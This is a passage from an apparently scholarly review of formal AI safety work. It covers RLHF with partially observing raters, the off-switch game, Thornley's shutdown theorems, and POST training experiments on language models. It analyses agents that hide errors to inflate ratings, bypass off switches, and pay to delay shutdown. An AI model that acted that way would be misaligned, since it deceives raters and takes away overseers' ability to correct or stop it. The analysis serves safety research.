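Turner's objection is more serious because it concerns whether the agent chooses its actions to maximise reward, and the argument's first assumption matters only if it does. Cohen thinks an agent that is very good at getting reward in unfamiliar settings must choose its actions this way. If he is wrong, an agent could have every ability the six assumptions require, work out exactly where its reward comes from, and still prefer the pizza. The premise is true by design for an agent programmed to plan for reward, but for a trained network it is an empirical claim, and we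 would need something like Turner's test to check it.

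## Full observability, deception and the off switch

Cohen's agent has to cover a camera before it can mislead whoever measures its performance. Many AI systems could mislead the person who rates their work without such a step, because that person already sees only part of the work. Theories of how people train and control such systems have mostly assumed that the person sees everything. Turner's pixel-flipping example already dropped full observability for the agent, and two other lines of work, one on deception and one on the off switch, drop it for the human.

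### Training on what the rater sees

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People repeatedly choose the better of two examples of a system's behaviour. The developers fit a reward function to these choices and train the system to score highly on it.

In the standard theory, each course of behaviour has a return, which is the total reward the rater would give it if they knew everything about it. Raters sometimes choose the worse of two courses, but they do so less often when the difference is large. If the returns are G₁ and G₂, the rater chooses the first with probability 1/(1 + e^(−β(G₁ − G₂))), where β measures how reliable the rater is. At β = 1, a rater chooses a course that is better by 1 about 73% of the time, and one that is better by 3 about 95% of the time. Developers can also use the formula to infer returns from choices. If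 raters with β = 1 choose one course 73% of the time, its return must be higher by about 1. With unlimited comparisons, developers can in theory recover all the returns up to a constant, which is enough to find the best policy even though raters make mistakes.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) changes this model so that the rater sees only observations, such as a log file. The rater forms a belief about what happened and compares the average returns under that belief. The developers still use the formula to infer returns from the rater's choices as if the rater had seen everything. They therefore recover how good each course of behaviour looks to the rater, and train the system to look good.

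In one of the paper's examples, an assistant program installs graphics drivers, which is worth 1 point. It can then try to install CUDA, a package that lets programs compute on the graphics card. Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5. The assistant can also attach a command that suppresses error messages. The user dislikes hidden failures, so hiding a failure subtracts one more point.

If only the drivers appear in the log, the assistant may have stopped there, or it may have tried CUDA, failed and hidden the failure. A rater who considers these equally likely would value such a log at (1 − 5)/2 = −2.

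| What happened | True return | How it looks |
|---|---:|---:|
| CUDA installed | 11 | 11 |
| CUDA failed, error in the log | −4 | −4 |
| CUDA failed, error hidden | −5 | −2 |
| Stopped after the drivers | 1 | −2 |

Suppose the CUDA installation succeeds half the time. If an assistant leaves errors in the log, its average reward is (11 − 4)/2 = 3.5, and appears to be the same. If it hides errors, its average reward is only 3, but appears to be (11 − 2)/2 = 4.5. Training therefore produces an assistant that hides its errors.

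A suspicious enough rater would prevent this. If the rater thinks a log with only the drivers has a more than 5/6 chance of concealing a failure, they rate it below an openly reported failure, and training produces the honest assistant. Lang and colleagues also ran the training with a simulated rater, and the assistant's behaviour switched exactly where the formula predicted.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

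Lang and colleagues define overestimation error as the average amount by which the rater overrates a policy's behaviour, counting zero whenever the rater doesn't overrate it. Underestimation error is the corresponding average for underrating. A policy shows deceptive inflation, compared with some reference policy, if it looks better to the rater and has a larger overestimation error. The assistant that hides errors meets this definition when compared with the honest one, because it looks better by 1 point and its overestimation error is 1.5 rather than 0.

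A policy shows overjustification if it is actually worse than the reference policy and has a smaller underestimation error. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who meets an adviser for one hour a week. The student could explain last week's work in fifteen minutes and spend the rest of the hour on what to do next, but uses the whole hour to prove how much work they did.

The assistant can do something similar. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only one time in ten, and the rater is 90% sure that a log showing only the drivers conceals a failure. The best policy is to stop after installing the drivers, which is worth 1, but the rater values it at −4.4. The rater correctly values trying openly to install CUDA at −2.5, and values hiding errors at about −2.9. Training therefore produces an assistant that tries to install CUDA and leaves any errors visible, even though the attempt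 usually fails. The rater's suspicion, which would have kept the assistant honest in the earlier case, now makes it waste effort.

The theorem applies when the state fully determines what the rater observes. Suppose training selects a policy that looks best to the rater but isn't truly optimal, while a truly optimal policy doesn't look best. Then the selected policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with the truly optimal one.

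We can prove this with simple arithmetic. On average, how good a policy looks equals how good it is, plus its overestimation error, minus its underestimation error. For the assistant that hides errors, this is 4.5 = 3 + 1.5 − 0. The selected policy looks better than the optimal one but is worse, so its overestimation error minus its underestimation error must be larger than the optimal policy's. That requires more overestimation, less underestimation or both. The only other conditions in the two definitions are that the policy looks better and that it is worse, and the theorem assumes both.

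The general theorem therefore adds little to its definitions. It assumes that what looks best and what is best will differ, so it can't be used to estimate how often they do. The examples support the argument more, because they show that the two can differ when a rater has an ordinary degree of trust.

### Changing the rater

The model assumes one idealised rater, with fixed preferences, whose choices follow the formula exactly. Lang and colleagues accept that real people don't follow the formula, but call it an optimistic assumption because they expect practical problems to be at least as bad as those in the model. This is plausible for tired or careless raters, but less so for raters who can do something the model doesn't allow, such as trying to run a program that needs CUDA.

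The rater in the model also doesn't know which policy produced the log. A rater who knew the policy exactly and reasoned perfectly would, on average, value it correctly. Knowing that the assistant always tries CUDA and hides its failures, this rater would value a log with only the drivers at −5, and hiding at its true 3 points. Lang and colleagues rightly consider this case unrealistic, but people who work with a system for months do learn some of its habits. Assuming that they learn nothing makes deceptive inflation look more likely than it would be with experienced raters.

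Another assumption is that the developers ignore the rater's limited view. Lang and colleagues relaxed it by giving the learning program the rater's exact beliefs. The modified program found the best policy in three of four test cases where ordinary RLHF had failed. It failed in the case we began with, where CUDA installs half the time and the rater is evenly split. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, so the program can infer from the rater's choices only an average of the rewards for these two kinds of success. It can fit those choices perfectly and still assign far too high a reward to success with the errors suppressed. The assistant may then go on hiding errors even though its developers know the rater's beliefs exactly. Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three successes to luck, because their theory predicted the same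 kind of ambiguity there.

### Deception without intent

Another of Lang and colleagues' examples helps to test whether the term "deceptive inflation" is loaded. An assistant installs Python and may then install NumPy, a mathematics package. With default settings, a successful NumPy installation leaves no message in the log. Suppose that a rater who sees a log mentioning only Python is 90% confident that NumPy was installed without a message. Training then produces an assistant that installs only Python. Its log is accurate and it has hidden nothing, but a NumPy installation is worth 5 points, so the rater overrates it by 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 points. This meets the formal definition of deceptive inflation, though many people would say that the rater had simply been too optimistic.

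Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues proposed a stricter definition in 2023, and *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) restates and applies it. One agent deceives another about a claim if it intentionally causes the other's decision, the other falsely believes the claim, and the deceiver doesn't believe it. An agent counts as believing a claim if it acts as it would after observing that the claim was true, and would act differently after observing that it was false. An agent intends an outcome if that outcome is its reason for choosing one policy over another. The test is whether the agent would be content with the other policy if the outcome were going to happen whatever the agent did.

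Their example is a war game. An army is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and it can defend its position or retreat. An enemy sees which it does and wants to attack only a weak army. The army gets 2 points for not being attacked, plus 1 point for doing what suits it, which is defending if strong and retreating if weak. Suppose the enemy attacks only armies that retreat. A weak army then gets 2 points for defending and 1 for retreating, so it defends, and the enemy takes it for a strong one. If the enemy were certain not to attack, the weak army would get 3 points for retreating and 2 for defending, so it would retreat. The weak army therefore defends to prevent the attack, and it deceives the enemy.

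The assistant that hides CUDA errors doesn't clearly meet this definition. The rater thinks a hidden failure and an early stop are equally likely, and rates the log −2. A rater who saw that the assistant had stopped early would rate it 1, and one who saw that it had hidden a failure would rate it −5. The rater acts on neither belief, so the assistant hasn't caused a false belief, although −2 is too high a rating for a hidden failure.

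The theorem also doesn't cover what the assistant would do if the rating were certain to be high. One trained assistant might suppress errors out of habit and continue even if nobody read the log, while another might suppress them only because it expects a better rating. Both could have the same policy in the situations that the model covers, and so the same overestimation and underestimation errors. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes intending to influence something from intending a particular outcome. An assistant that writes long logs to prove its honesty may intend to influence the rating just as much as one that hides errors, but it isn't trying to make the rating wrong.

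The assistant's intentions may hardly matter to a user whose software doesn't work, but they matter more to developers who want to fix the problem. If the developers change the system so that errors always appear in the log, an assistant with a bad habit can no longer do harm by it, but one that was aiming for the high rating would have a reason to look for another way to get it. Lang and colleagues' theorem is a good reason to worry about misleading behaviour, but people shouldn't cite it as proof that RLHF produces schemers.

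### A robot that waits for permission

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proves a reassuring theorem about a robot whose only aim is to maximise a person's utility, but which is unsure what the person wants. The robot has a plan worth U to the person. It can carry out the plan at once, bypassing the off switch; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or propose the plan and wait for the person to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

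Suppose the person is rational and allows the plan only if U is at least 0. If U is positive, the robot gets U by waiting, the same as by acting at once. If U is negative, the person switches the robot off and it gets 0, which is better than acting. So waiting is never worse than either alternative. If the robot thinks U could be positive or negative, waiting is strictly better on average.

For example, suppose the robot believes U is equally likely to be anywhere between −0.5 and 1.5. Acting at once is worth 0.5 on average. If the robot waits, the person approves with probability 3/4, and approved plans are worth 0.75 on average, so waiting is worth 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625. The extra 0.0625 comes from the bad plans the person stops, which have a probability of 1/4 and an average value of −0.25.

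The robot doesn't resist the switch because it is uncertain about the value of its plan, and it learns from being shut down that the plan was bad. An agent in Turner and colleagues' theorems has a settled reward function, so shutdown is a loss for it. The robot has a reason to allow shutdown only if the person's choice depends on the plan's value. If lightning struck the switch half the time regardless of that value, waiting would be worth only 0.25, and the robot would act at once.

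Suppose the person makes the wrong choice at a rate e, whatever the value of the plan. If the robot waits, it gets a share 1 − e of the 0.5625 from good plans and bears a share e of the 0.0625 loss from bad ones. Waiting is then worth 0.5625 − 0.625e, while bypassing the switch is worth 0.5, so the robot does better to bypass the switch if the person errs more than one time in ten. If the robot is certain that its plan is good, it does better to bypass the switch at any error rate above zero. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result in a different model, where a robot facing a person of limited rationality leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain.

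Hadfield-Menell and colleagues discuss this themselves, noting that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool would be irresponsible to offer the child an off switch. They also use a milder model of error, in which the person makes mistakes mostly when little is at stake. The person lets the plan go ahead with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where a larger β means a less reliable person. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls this formula and the original paper's bell-shaped beliefs typically unrealistic. It allows arbitrary beliefs and patterns of error instead, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

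### A hotel booking

In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) describes Rob, a digital assistant deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob believes the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once has an expected value of 40, and asking Alice first has an expected value of 40.5 if her answers are perfectly reliable. The advantage of asking is small because Rob is already 90% sure she will like the hotel. If Alice's answer misleads Rob more than about 1.2% of the time, Rob does better to book without asking. Her answer could be misleading because of a bad connection, or because she is lying or deceiving herself about what she wants.

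The threshold depends heavily on how confident Rob is. It also depends on the pattern of Alice's mistakes, which Neth assumes are equally likely whatever is at stake. We can compare three beliefs under that assumption and under Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' formula, averaging Alice's error rate over everything that Rob considers possible:

| Rob's belief about the plan's value | Chance that the plan is bad | Equal errors at all stakes | Errors mostly at low stakes |
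|---|---:|---:|---:|
| −40 to 60 | 40% | 31% | 36% |
| −0.5 to 1.5 | 25% | 10% | 20% |
| −10 to 90 | 10% | 1.2% | 8% |

The last two columns give the error rate above which Rob stops asking. If Alice errs mostly about things that hardly matter, this threshold is several times higher in the hotel case, so 1.2% is too strict a standard for some kinds of error. But in both columns the threshold falls as Rob grows more confident, and a sufficiently confident assistant would overrule a person who is almost always right.

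This is a serious problem for the approach, because its purpose was to spare designers from writing down human preferences correctly. A robot that was uncertain about those preferences was supposed to defer to us and learn them. Once people can send misleading signals, whether the robot defers depends on the beliefs it starts with, and Neth presumes that getting these right is just as hard as writing down the right reward function. For example, a robot that wrongly starts out almost certain that people would like a permanently orange sky might not ask them.

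Neth also distinguishes learning from a person's answer from deferring to it. Suppose Alice's answer is misleading 2% of the time. If she refuses the hotel, Rob should conclude that there is about an 84% chance she dislikes it. But she could lose at most 10 and gain as much as 90, so booking is still worth about 2.8 to her on average. Rob would therefore listen to her answer and then book the hotel regardless. *The Veto Variable* describes a related condition, which it credits to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. If the robot can get the same information elsewhere, it may prefer to disable the switch, find out what the person wants, and then decide. In the example with values between −0.5 and 1.5, a robot that could find out U for itself would expect 0.5625, compared with about 0.531 from waiting for a person who errs 5% of the time.

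Neth also objects that an agent might not want to learn at all. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their theorem to I. J. Good's 1967 proof that free information never makes a decision worse in expectation. Good's proof applies to agents that maximise expected utility and are certain they will update their probabilities correctly when they get new evidence. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes can rationally refuse information, because the information might mislead it. Exact updating is also computationally intractable in general, so a realistic agent should not be certain that it will update correctly.

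None of this refutes the theorem of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, who never claimed that a robot would defer to an unreliable person. Neth is criticizing the hope, expressed by Stuart Russell, of building provably beneficial machines. Neth concludes that strong assumptions give interesting guarantees that may not apply to real agents, while weak assumptions apply to more agents but guarantee very little. Thorstad drew much the same lesson about theorems that predict disaster.

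### When the robot knows something the person doesn't

The original game also assumes that the person knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption, but the person is still perfectly rational and still shares the same payoff with the AI.

In one of their games, a person wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only she knows which. The AI has a piece of code that suits either the old version or the new one, and only the AI knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

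| Version | Old code | New code |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the AI always waits for permission, the person learns nothing about the code. On version 1.0, running it is worth (3 − 5)/2 = −1 on average, so she refuses. On version 2.0 it is worth (−1 + 5)/2 = 2, so she agrees. The average payoff over the four combinations is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

The person and the AI can do better if the AI runs old code at once and waits only when it has new code. The person then knows that a request for permission means new code, and she agrees only if the version is 2.0. The average payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. Under the best policy, the AI therefore bypasses the off switch half the time, even though the person is rational and the AI has the same payoffs as she does.

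Garber and colleagues prove that if the person knows everything the AI knows, there is always a best pair of policies in which the AI waits every time. This holds even if neither of them knows the full state of the world, so the result depends on who knows more. If the AI knows everything the person knows, there is a best pair in which it never waits.

It would be natural to conclude that the AI will defer more if we tell the person more. Garber and colleagues show that the opposite can happen. In another version of the game, the computer runs version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the code is of type A or type B:

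| Version | Type A | Type B |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

If the person can see only the first digit of the version number, the AI does best to wait every time. If she can see the whole number, it does best to run type A code at once and wait only with type B. She can then infer from a request for permission that the code is type B, and use the version number to refuse on 1.0 and agree on 1.1. The average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3, but the AI bypasses her half the time. Garber and colleagues find similar reversals when the AI knows less or can send more messages. Making the person better informed can reduce deference even if she infers nothing from the AI's requests, so the reversals don't depend entirely on requests serving as signals.

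In each game, the AI bypasses the off switch because doing so makes the person better off by her own measure, so somebody who trusted the payoffs completely would have no reason to object. Garber and colleagues argue that a payoff function may not represent everything people care about, in which case an AI that bypasses the switch to maximise it could do harm. That concern is reasonable, because people want an off switch mainly for occasions when the AI's objective is wrong. But the model contains no such occasion, so it shows that an incentive to avoid shutdown exists without showing that acting on it would be bad. Garber and colleagues also leave open whether situations like their examples arise often, and they assume that each game has a single round and that asking carries no penalty.

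### Which way an idealisation errs

Full observability is a false assumption that made models understate the danger. Critics of the power-seeking theorems often draw the opposite conclusion from a false assumption, that the theorem exaggerates the danger. If the rater sees everything, RLHF finds the best policy, and if a rational person knows everything the robot knows, the robot never needs to bypass the off switch. Deception and resistance to shutdown appeared when theorists made the models more realistic.

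The assumption of coherent utilities also supports both alarming and reassuring conclusions. Amodei objects to it because it helps to produce single-minded agents that seek power. But Good's theorem and the argument that a robot will want to hear from us before it acts also assume an agent that maximises expected utility. Showing that real systems don't do this would therefore weaken both the case for expecting them to seize power and one reason for expecting them to defer to us.

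The false assumptions within a single model can also bias its result in different directions. Lang and colleagues' model assumes that raters know nothing about the assistant's habits, so hidden errors earn more reward than they would with experienced raters. It also assumes that raters choose according to a simple formula, which may make them look more reliable than they are. Both assumptions are false, and they push the result in opposite directions by amounts that nobody has measured.

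Even if the truth lies between two models, the right conclusion may not lie between theirs. In the game with three versions, the AI waits every time when the person sees only the first digit of the version number, but only half the time when she sees the whole number. If she could also see the type of code, she would know everything the AI knows, and it could go back to waiting every time. Someone who had studied only the first and last cases would wrongly predict that the AI always waits in the middle one too.

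## Using a theorem's assumptions to look for safe designs

If a bad result disappears when one assumption changes, a critic may see a weak theorem where a designer sees something to change. Turner's tendency to avoid death vanished when the agent's utility depended on its actions, and Cohen found several designs by denying an assumption in his own argument about tampering. This suggests a reply to the charge that theorists build in their conclusions:

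1. A theorem proves that an agent with features A, B and C will do something dangerous.
2. An agent that will not do it must therefore lack A, B or C.
3. Designers can go through the features and ask which of them a useful agent could do without.
4. If leaving out one of those features also prevents the danger, they should build an agent without it.

Point 2 follows from point 1 by logic alone. It holds even if the theorist chose A, B and C to get an alarming result, so the reply can work even when the theorem is useless as a forecast.

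In *The Shutdown Problem* (2024), Thornley uses the assumptions of his own theorems to look for a safe design. He wants an agent that shuts down when people press a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He says we should never be more confident that an agent will leave the button alone than that it violates at least one of the theorems' conditions. An engineer who is only 30% sure that an agent violates a condition should be at most 30% sure that it will leave the button alone.

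### Three theorems about a button

A trajectory is a full sequence of states and actions. In Thornley's framework, a lottery assigns probabilities to trajectories according to the agent's own beliefs. Suppose an agent expects people to press the shutdown button with probability 0.5 if it doesn't interfere. It can also choose Prevent, which lowers the probability to 0.2, or Cause, which raises it to 0.9. The choice affects nothing else. Thornley calls this a shutdown-influencing state.

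His First Theorem concerns an agent that thinks one step ahead and prefers a higher chance of getting the outcome it prefers. Its preferences don't form cycles or depend on which other options are available, and it doesn't care about interfering with the button for its own sake. If this agent prefers what happens when nobody presses the button, it will choose Prevent, because that gives it a 0.8 chance of the better outcome instead of 0.5, and if it prefers what happens when somebody presses it, it will choose Cause.

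The Second Theorem shows why a useful agent would often have such a preference. Suppose an agent's job is to discover facts, and it can find between zero and five in either a short trajectory or a long one. When the length is the same, it prefers more facts to fewer. There are 36 ways to pair a short trajectory with a long one. If the agent can compare every pair of options, it can be indifferent in at most six of these pairs, so it must have a preference in at least 30. This is because each short trajectory can match at most one long one. For example, the agent can't be indifferent between three facts in a short trajectory and both two and three in a long one, because it prefers three to two.

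In the Third Theorem, the agent has to give up some utility to interfere with the button. Let ⟨5, 5⟩ be a trajectory in which the agent gets a utility of 5 now and 5 later, and ⟨5, shutdown⟩ one in which it gets 5 now and then shuts down. A moderately patient agent prefers ⟨4, 7⟩ to ⟨5, 5⟩, and ⟨5, 5⟩ to ⟨6, 3⟩. If it likes ⟨5, 5⟩ at least as much as ⟨5, shutdown⟩, it also prefers ⟨4, 7⟩ to ⟨5, shutdown⟩, so it will give up 1 now to avoid shutdown. Otherwise it prefers ⟨5, shutdown⟩ to ⟨6, 3⟩, so it will give up 1 now to bring shutdown about. More patient agents will give up more. In one of Thornley's examples, an agent gives up discovering 50 facts now so that it can stay on and discover 101 later.

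In the exact conditions below, to "weakly prefer" one option to another is to prefer it or be indifferent between them, and pX + (1 − p)Y is a lottery that gives X with probability p and Y otherwise.

| Condition | Exact statement | Theorems |
|---|---|---|
| Option Set Independence | If the agent weakly prefers X to Y given one set of options, it does so given every set | All three |
| Transitivity | If it weakly prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it weakly prefers X to Z | All three |
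| Backward Induction | It predicts what it would choose or get at the next step, after each action and in each resulting state, and works out the lottery for each present action from these predictions | First |
| Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation | It is indifferent between trajectories that differ only in its actions in shutdown-influencing states | First |
| Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries | It is indifferent between lotteries that differ only in how they divide probability between parts it is indifferent between | First |
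| Better Chances | Whenever p > q, it prefers X to Y if and only if it prefers pX + (1 − p)Y to qX + (1 − q)Y | First |
| Completeness | For all X and Y, it weakly prefers X to Y, or Y to X, or both | Second, Third |
| Pareto Indifference | It is indifferent between trajectories with the same utility at every step and the same shutdown time | Third |

The Third Theorem also requires the agent to be patient, as in the trades above. In general, the agent would give up an amount e earlier to gain ke later, and would refuse to gain e earlier if this meant losing le later. Under the theorem's assumptions, the agent will give up e earlier either to prevent shutdown or to cause it.

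In Thornley's theorem, "preventing" shutdown means doing anything that makes people less likely to press the button, even politely requesting five more minutes. Thorstad grants that many agents would plausibly expect to do more good by staying on, and would therefore favour preventing shutdown under Thornley's conditions. He then asks whether this supports a claim of catastrophic difficulty. The theorem alone doesn't, since it applies equally to an agent that can only ask to stay on and to one that can copy itself to another server.

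### Which condition to give up

Thornley asks whether developers could train a useful agent that violates each condition, and whether the violation would keep people in control of the button. An agent without Backward Induction wouldn't think even one step ahead. Better Chances seems necessary for acting sensibly under uncertainty. Developers could perhaps train agents with intransitive preferences, but it is hard to see how this would keep people in control. An impatient agent would give up less to interfere with the button, but would also be less useful.

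A more natural idea is to train the agent to dislike interfering with the button. Thornley doubts that anyone could be confident that the training had worked. An agent punished for blocking a person's path to the button might learn to avoid only that. It could still build a decoy button, make threats or talk people out of pressing the real one. Even an agent with a general aversion to interfering might do so if it later found an unusually good opportunity to achieve its goals.

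Stuart Armstrong proposed in 2015 to correct the agent's utility function so that the agent was always indifferent to whether the button was pressed. This would violate Option Set Independence. Thornley sees some promise in the idea, but notes that Nate Soares and colleagues found several ways such agents would still fail to shut down properly. He ends the paper without a condition for which both answers are clearly yes, and says he is exploring completeness.

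He gives up completeness because the Second Theorem relies on it. An agent with incomplete preferences can lack a preference between two options and still lack one after either is slightly improved, as with the holidays in the mountains and by the sea. It could therefore care a great deal about doing its job well without caring how long it runs.

### Preferences only between trajectories of the same length

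In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) develops this into a proposal. POST stands for Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories. An agent satisfies POST if it has preferences between many pairs of trajectories in which it shuts down at the same time, but no preference between any two in which it shuts down at different times.

Suppose a robot will run until noon or until six. By noon it can sort two parcels or four, and by six it can sort six or nine. A POST robot prefers four to two if it stops at noon, and nine to six if it stops at six, but it has no preference between any noon result and any six o'clock result. Its preferences must be incomplete, because if it were indifferent between four parcels by noon and six parcels by six o'clock, it would have to prefer nine by six o'clock to four by noon, which it does not.

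In real settings the robot can usually affect only the probability of each length. Thornley proves that POST, together with other conditions, implies a rule he calls Neutrality+. For two lotteries X and Y that give some probability to the same finite set of lengths, add up the agent's expected utility given each length. The agent chooses X if

Σ u(X | l) > Σ u(Y | l),

where l runs over the lengths. The probabilities of the lengths themselves do not appear. The agent behaves like someone who is sure they cannot affect when they will die, and simply makes the best of each possibility.

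For example, an assistant is writing a legal summary and has a 65% chance of shutting down early and a 35% chance of shutting down late. Its summary will score 3 if it shuts down early and 9 if it shuts down late. It could write a script that changes the chances to 25% and 75%, but the lost time would lower the scores to 1 and 7. An agent that maximises its expected score compares 0.65 × 3 + 0.35 × 9 = 5.1 with 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 7 = 5.5, and writes the script. If a point is worth the same whether shutdown is early or late, an agent that follows Neutrality+ adds the scores without weighting them by probability. It compares 3 + 9 = 12 with 1 + 7 = 8, and keeps working on the summary.

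### Training for neutrality

Researchers who train for POST define preference by behaviour. An agent prefers one option if it always chooses that option, and lacks a preference if it chooses at random. They therefore want an agent that picks a length at random and then does as well as possible within that length.

Their method puts the agent through the same environment many times and lowers its reward for repeating a length. On run i the reward is

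λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m,

where λ is a constant between 0 and 1, a is the number of earlier runs with the same length, k is the number of available lengths, c is the agent's score and m is the best possible score for that length. Dividing by m means that a long run earns no more than a short one just because it offers more.

With two runs, two lengths and λ = 0.9, an agent that always gets the best score for its chosen length earns 1 on the first run. On the second, it earns 0.949 if it repeats the length and 1.054 if it changes. Always choosing the long run earns 1.949 in total, while tossing a coin each time earns about 2.001 on average. Alternating would earn more, but Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) don't let the agent see or remember its earlier choices, so the coin toss is the best it can do. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, they prove that this holds in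 general for more than one run. They first tried the method on simple agents in a single grid.

In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks to collect coins in grids of up to five by five squares. Each grid contained a button that delayed shutdown. They trained the agents on 976 grids and tested them on 200 new ones. They scored neutrality from 0, for an agent that always chose the same length of time before shutdown, to 1, for one that chose two lengths equally often. Agents trained with an ordinary reward scored 0, while those trained with the new reward scored 0.75 under one learning algorithm and 0.77 under another. An agent that chose one of two lengths a little under 80% of the time would also score 0.75, so the agents trained with the new reward chose randomly but not with equal probability.

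The results for language models changed a lot during 2026. In the April version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, a small Llama model chose to influence its human overseer in 47% of test cases, compared with 91% after ordinary training. A later version used two larger models and reported that the average probability of influencing shutdown fell from 0.62 to 0.30 in one and from 0.42 to 0.23 in the other. On 7 October the researchers announced that the order of the answer options had partly driven some of their earlier language-model results. They repeated the work with four other models, shuffling the options and letting the models reason before answering.

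The October update of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* describes training models on 2,048 written scenarios in which they chose between definite shutdown times, with 32 answers to each scenario and five training runs per condition. One test used 500 new scenarios of this kind. Another used 500 scenarios like the legal summary, in which the model could lower its score at every length to make a late shutdown more likely. A follow-up test used 300 scenarios in which doing so raised the expected score by only 0.25 to 0.6 points.

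| Model | Training | Neutrality | Paid to influence shutdown | Paid when the gain was small |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-14B | Ordinary | 0.03 | 87% | 71% |
| | POST | 0.80 | 68% | 45% |
| Gemma 4 12B | Ordinary | 0.02 | 98% | 91% |
| | POST | 0.76 | 93% | 73% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | Ordinary | 0.06 | 86% | 76% |
| | POST | 0.65 | 66% | 48% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Ordinary | 0.04 | 94% | 93% |
| | POST | 0.88 | 75% | 71% |

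Training for POST reduced payments in every model, but all four still paid most of the time in the main test. The last column deserves some caution because the researchers designed that test after noticing that the effect was largest when the gain was small.

The training seems to have changed what the models respond to, rather than just making every choice more random. More randomness would also pull a rate of 87% down towards 50%, but two models fell below 50% in the follow-up test. And when an action that shifted shutdown raised the models' score at one length without lowering it at the other, they still took it in at least 95% of cases. How much of the change was due to POST in particular is less certain, since the researchers found no other way to make a model equally random for comparison.

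### Leaving out a feature is not enough

The argument from danger to design can go wrong at point 4. If A and B together imply danger, it is a logical mistake to infer that an agent without A is safe, because that agent may be dangerous for another reason.

Under Thornley's theorems, giving a robot incomplete preferences helps only if it lacks a preference between some long and short trajectories. For example, a robot may have no preference between sorting parcels and sorting letters, even when somebody slightly improves one of the jobs. Its preferences are then incomplete. But if it still prefers every long trajectory to every short one, the First Theorem, which doesn't require completeness, implies that it will choose Prevent.

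Thornley avoids this mistake by specifying where the gaps should be and proving the separate result his design needs, that POST and his other conditions imply Neutrality+. He argues for the remaining step, from Neutrality+ to an agent that people can shut down, but does not prove it. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also combines incompleteness with other features. It models the shutdown problem as a robot assisting a person, and requires that blocking a shutdown the person wants always be a dominated choice.

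A neutral agent won't accept lower scores in order to disable its off switch, but it has no objection to disabling it. If the fastest way to finish the legal summary happens to disconnect the switch, and raises the scores from 3 and 9 to 4 and 10, Neutrality+ requires the agent to disconnect it. If disconnecting the switch leaves both scores unchanged, the rule leaves the choice open.

A defender's best answer is that resisting shutdown nearly always sets back the agent's goals because, as Thornley points out, it takes time the agent could spend on them. The Third Theorem shows that this loss may be too small to deter a patient agent with complete preferences. A neutral agent gains nothing from the extra running time as such, so even a small loss should deter it. This is a good reason to expect less deliberate resistance, but it doesn't cover actions that the agent has other reasons to take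 and that disable the shutdown button as a side effect.

### Whether a useful agent can stay incomplete

Completeness might also be part of what makes an agent useful. In one of Cullen and colleagues' example grids, the agent can collect a coin worth 2 in a short run or a coin worth 4 in a long run. An ordinary agent always collects the coin worth 4. A perfectly neutral agent collects 3 on average but gets the same usefulness score, because the researchers compare its result only with the best possible result for the chosen length. So the higher usefulness they report for POST agents in the grids, 0.74 compared with 0.64 to 0.67, doesn't mean that those agents collected more in total.

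Thornley argues that neutral agents would still be useful in the ordinary sense. Outside the grids, an agent seldom chooses its shutdown time outright. It faces some chance of shutdown at each moment, and if it follows Neutrality+, it tries to work well whenever shutdown comes. The argument is plausible for an assistant whose users decide when it stops, but less so for one that must sometimes interrupt its work to keep itself running, for instance by recharging a battery halfway through a delivery. The researchers have not yet tested this kind of usefulness.

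Even if developers train an agent to have the right gaps in its preferences, later training might fill them. One suggested reason is that gaps lead agents to pursue dominated strategies. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* presents theorems against this claim, which is part of the wider dispute over coherence.

Training with an ordinary reward is a more immediate concern. Training the original Qwen3-14B on the same scenarios with an ordinary reward lowered its neutrality score from 0.23 to 0.03. The share of answers in which the model gave something up to influence shutdown rose from 81% to 87%. Whenever longer runs earn higher scores, training for high scores teaches a model to prefer longer runs. The defenders propose using the POST reward in the environments where companies would train their agents anyway. That might work, but only as long as every later stage of training also uses that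 reward.

Developers might also find it as hard to instil POST reliably as to give the agent the right goals in the first place. Thornley replies that POST is simpler, because a training program can easily record how long a run lasted, whereas nobody has a formula for "manipulating the button" or for what people want. But a simple test of POST can miss problems, as it did with gpt-oss-20b. The model scored 0.88 for neutrality, close to the roughly 0.90 expected from a model that chooses perfectly evenly, given only eight answers per scenario. Yet it chose to pay to influence shutdown in 75% of answers. Either its neutrality didn't extend to lotteries or it lacked one of the other conditions in Thornley's proof.

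### Other routes to the same behaviour

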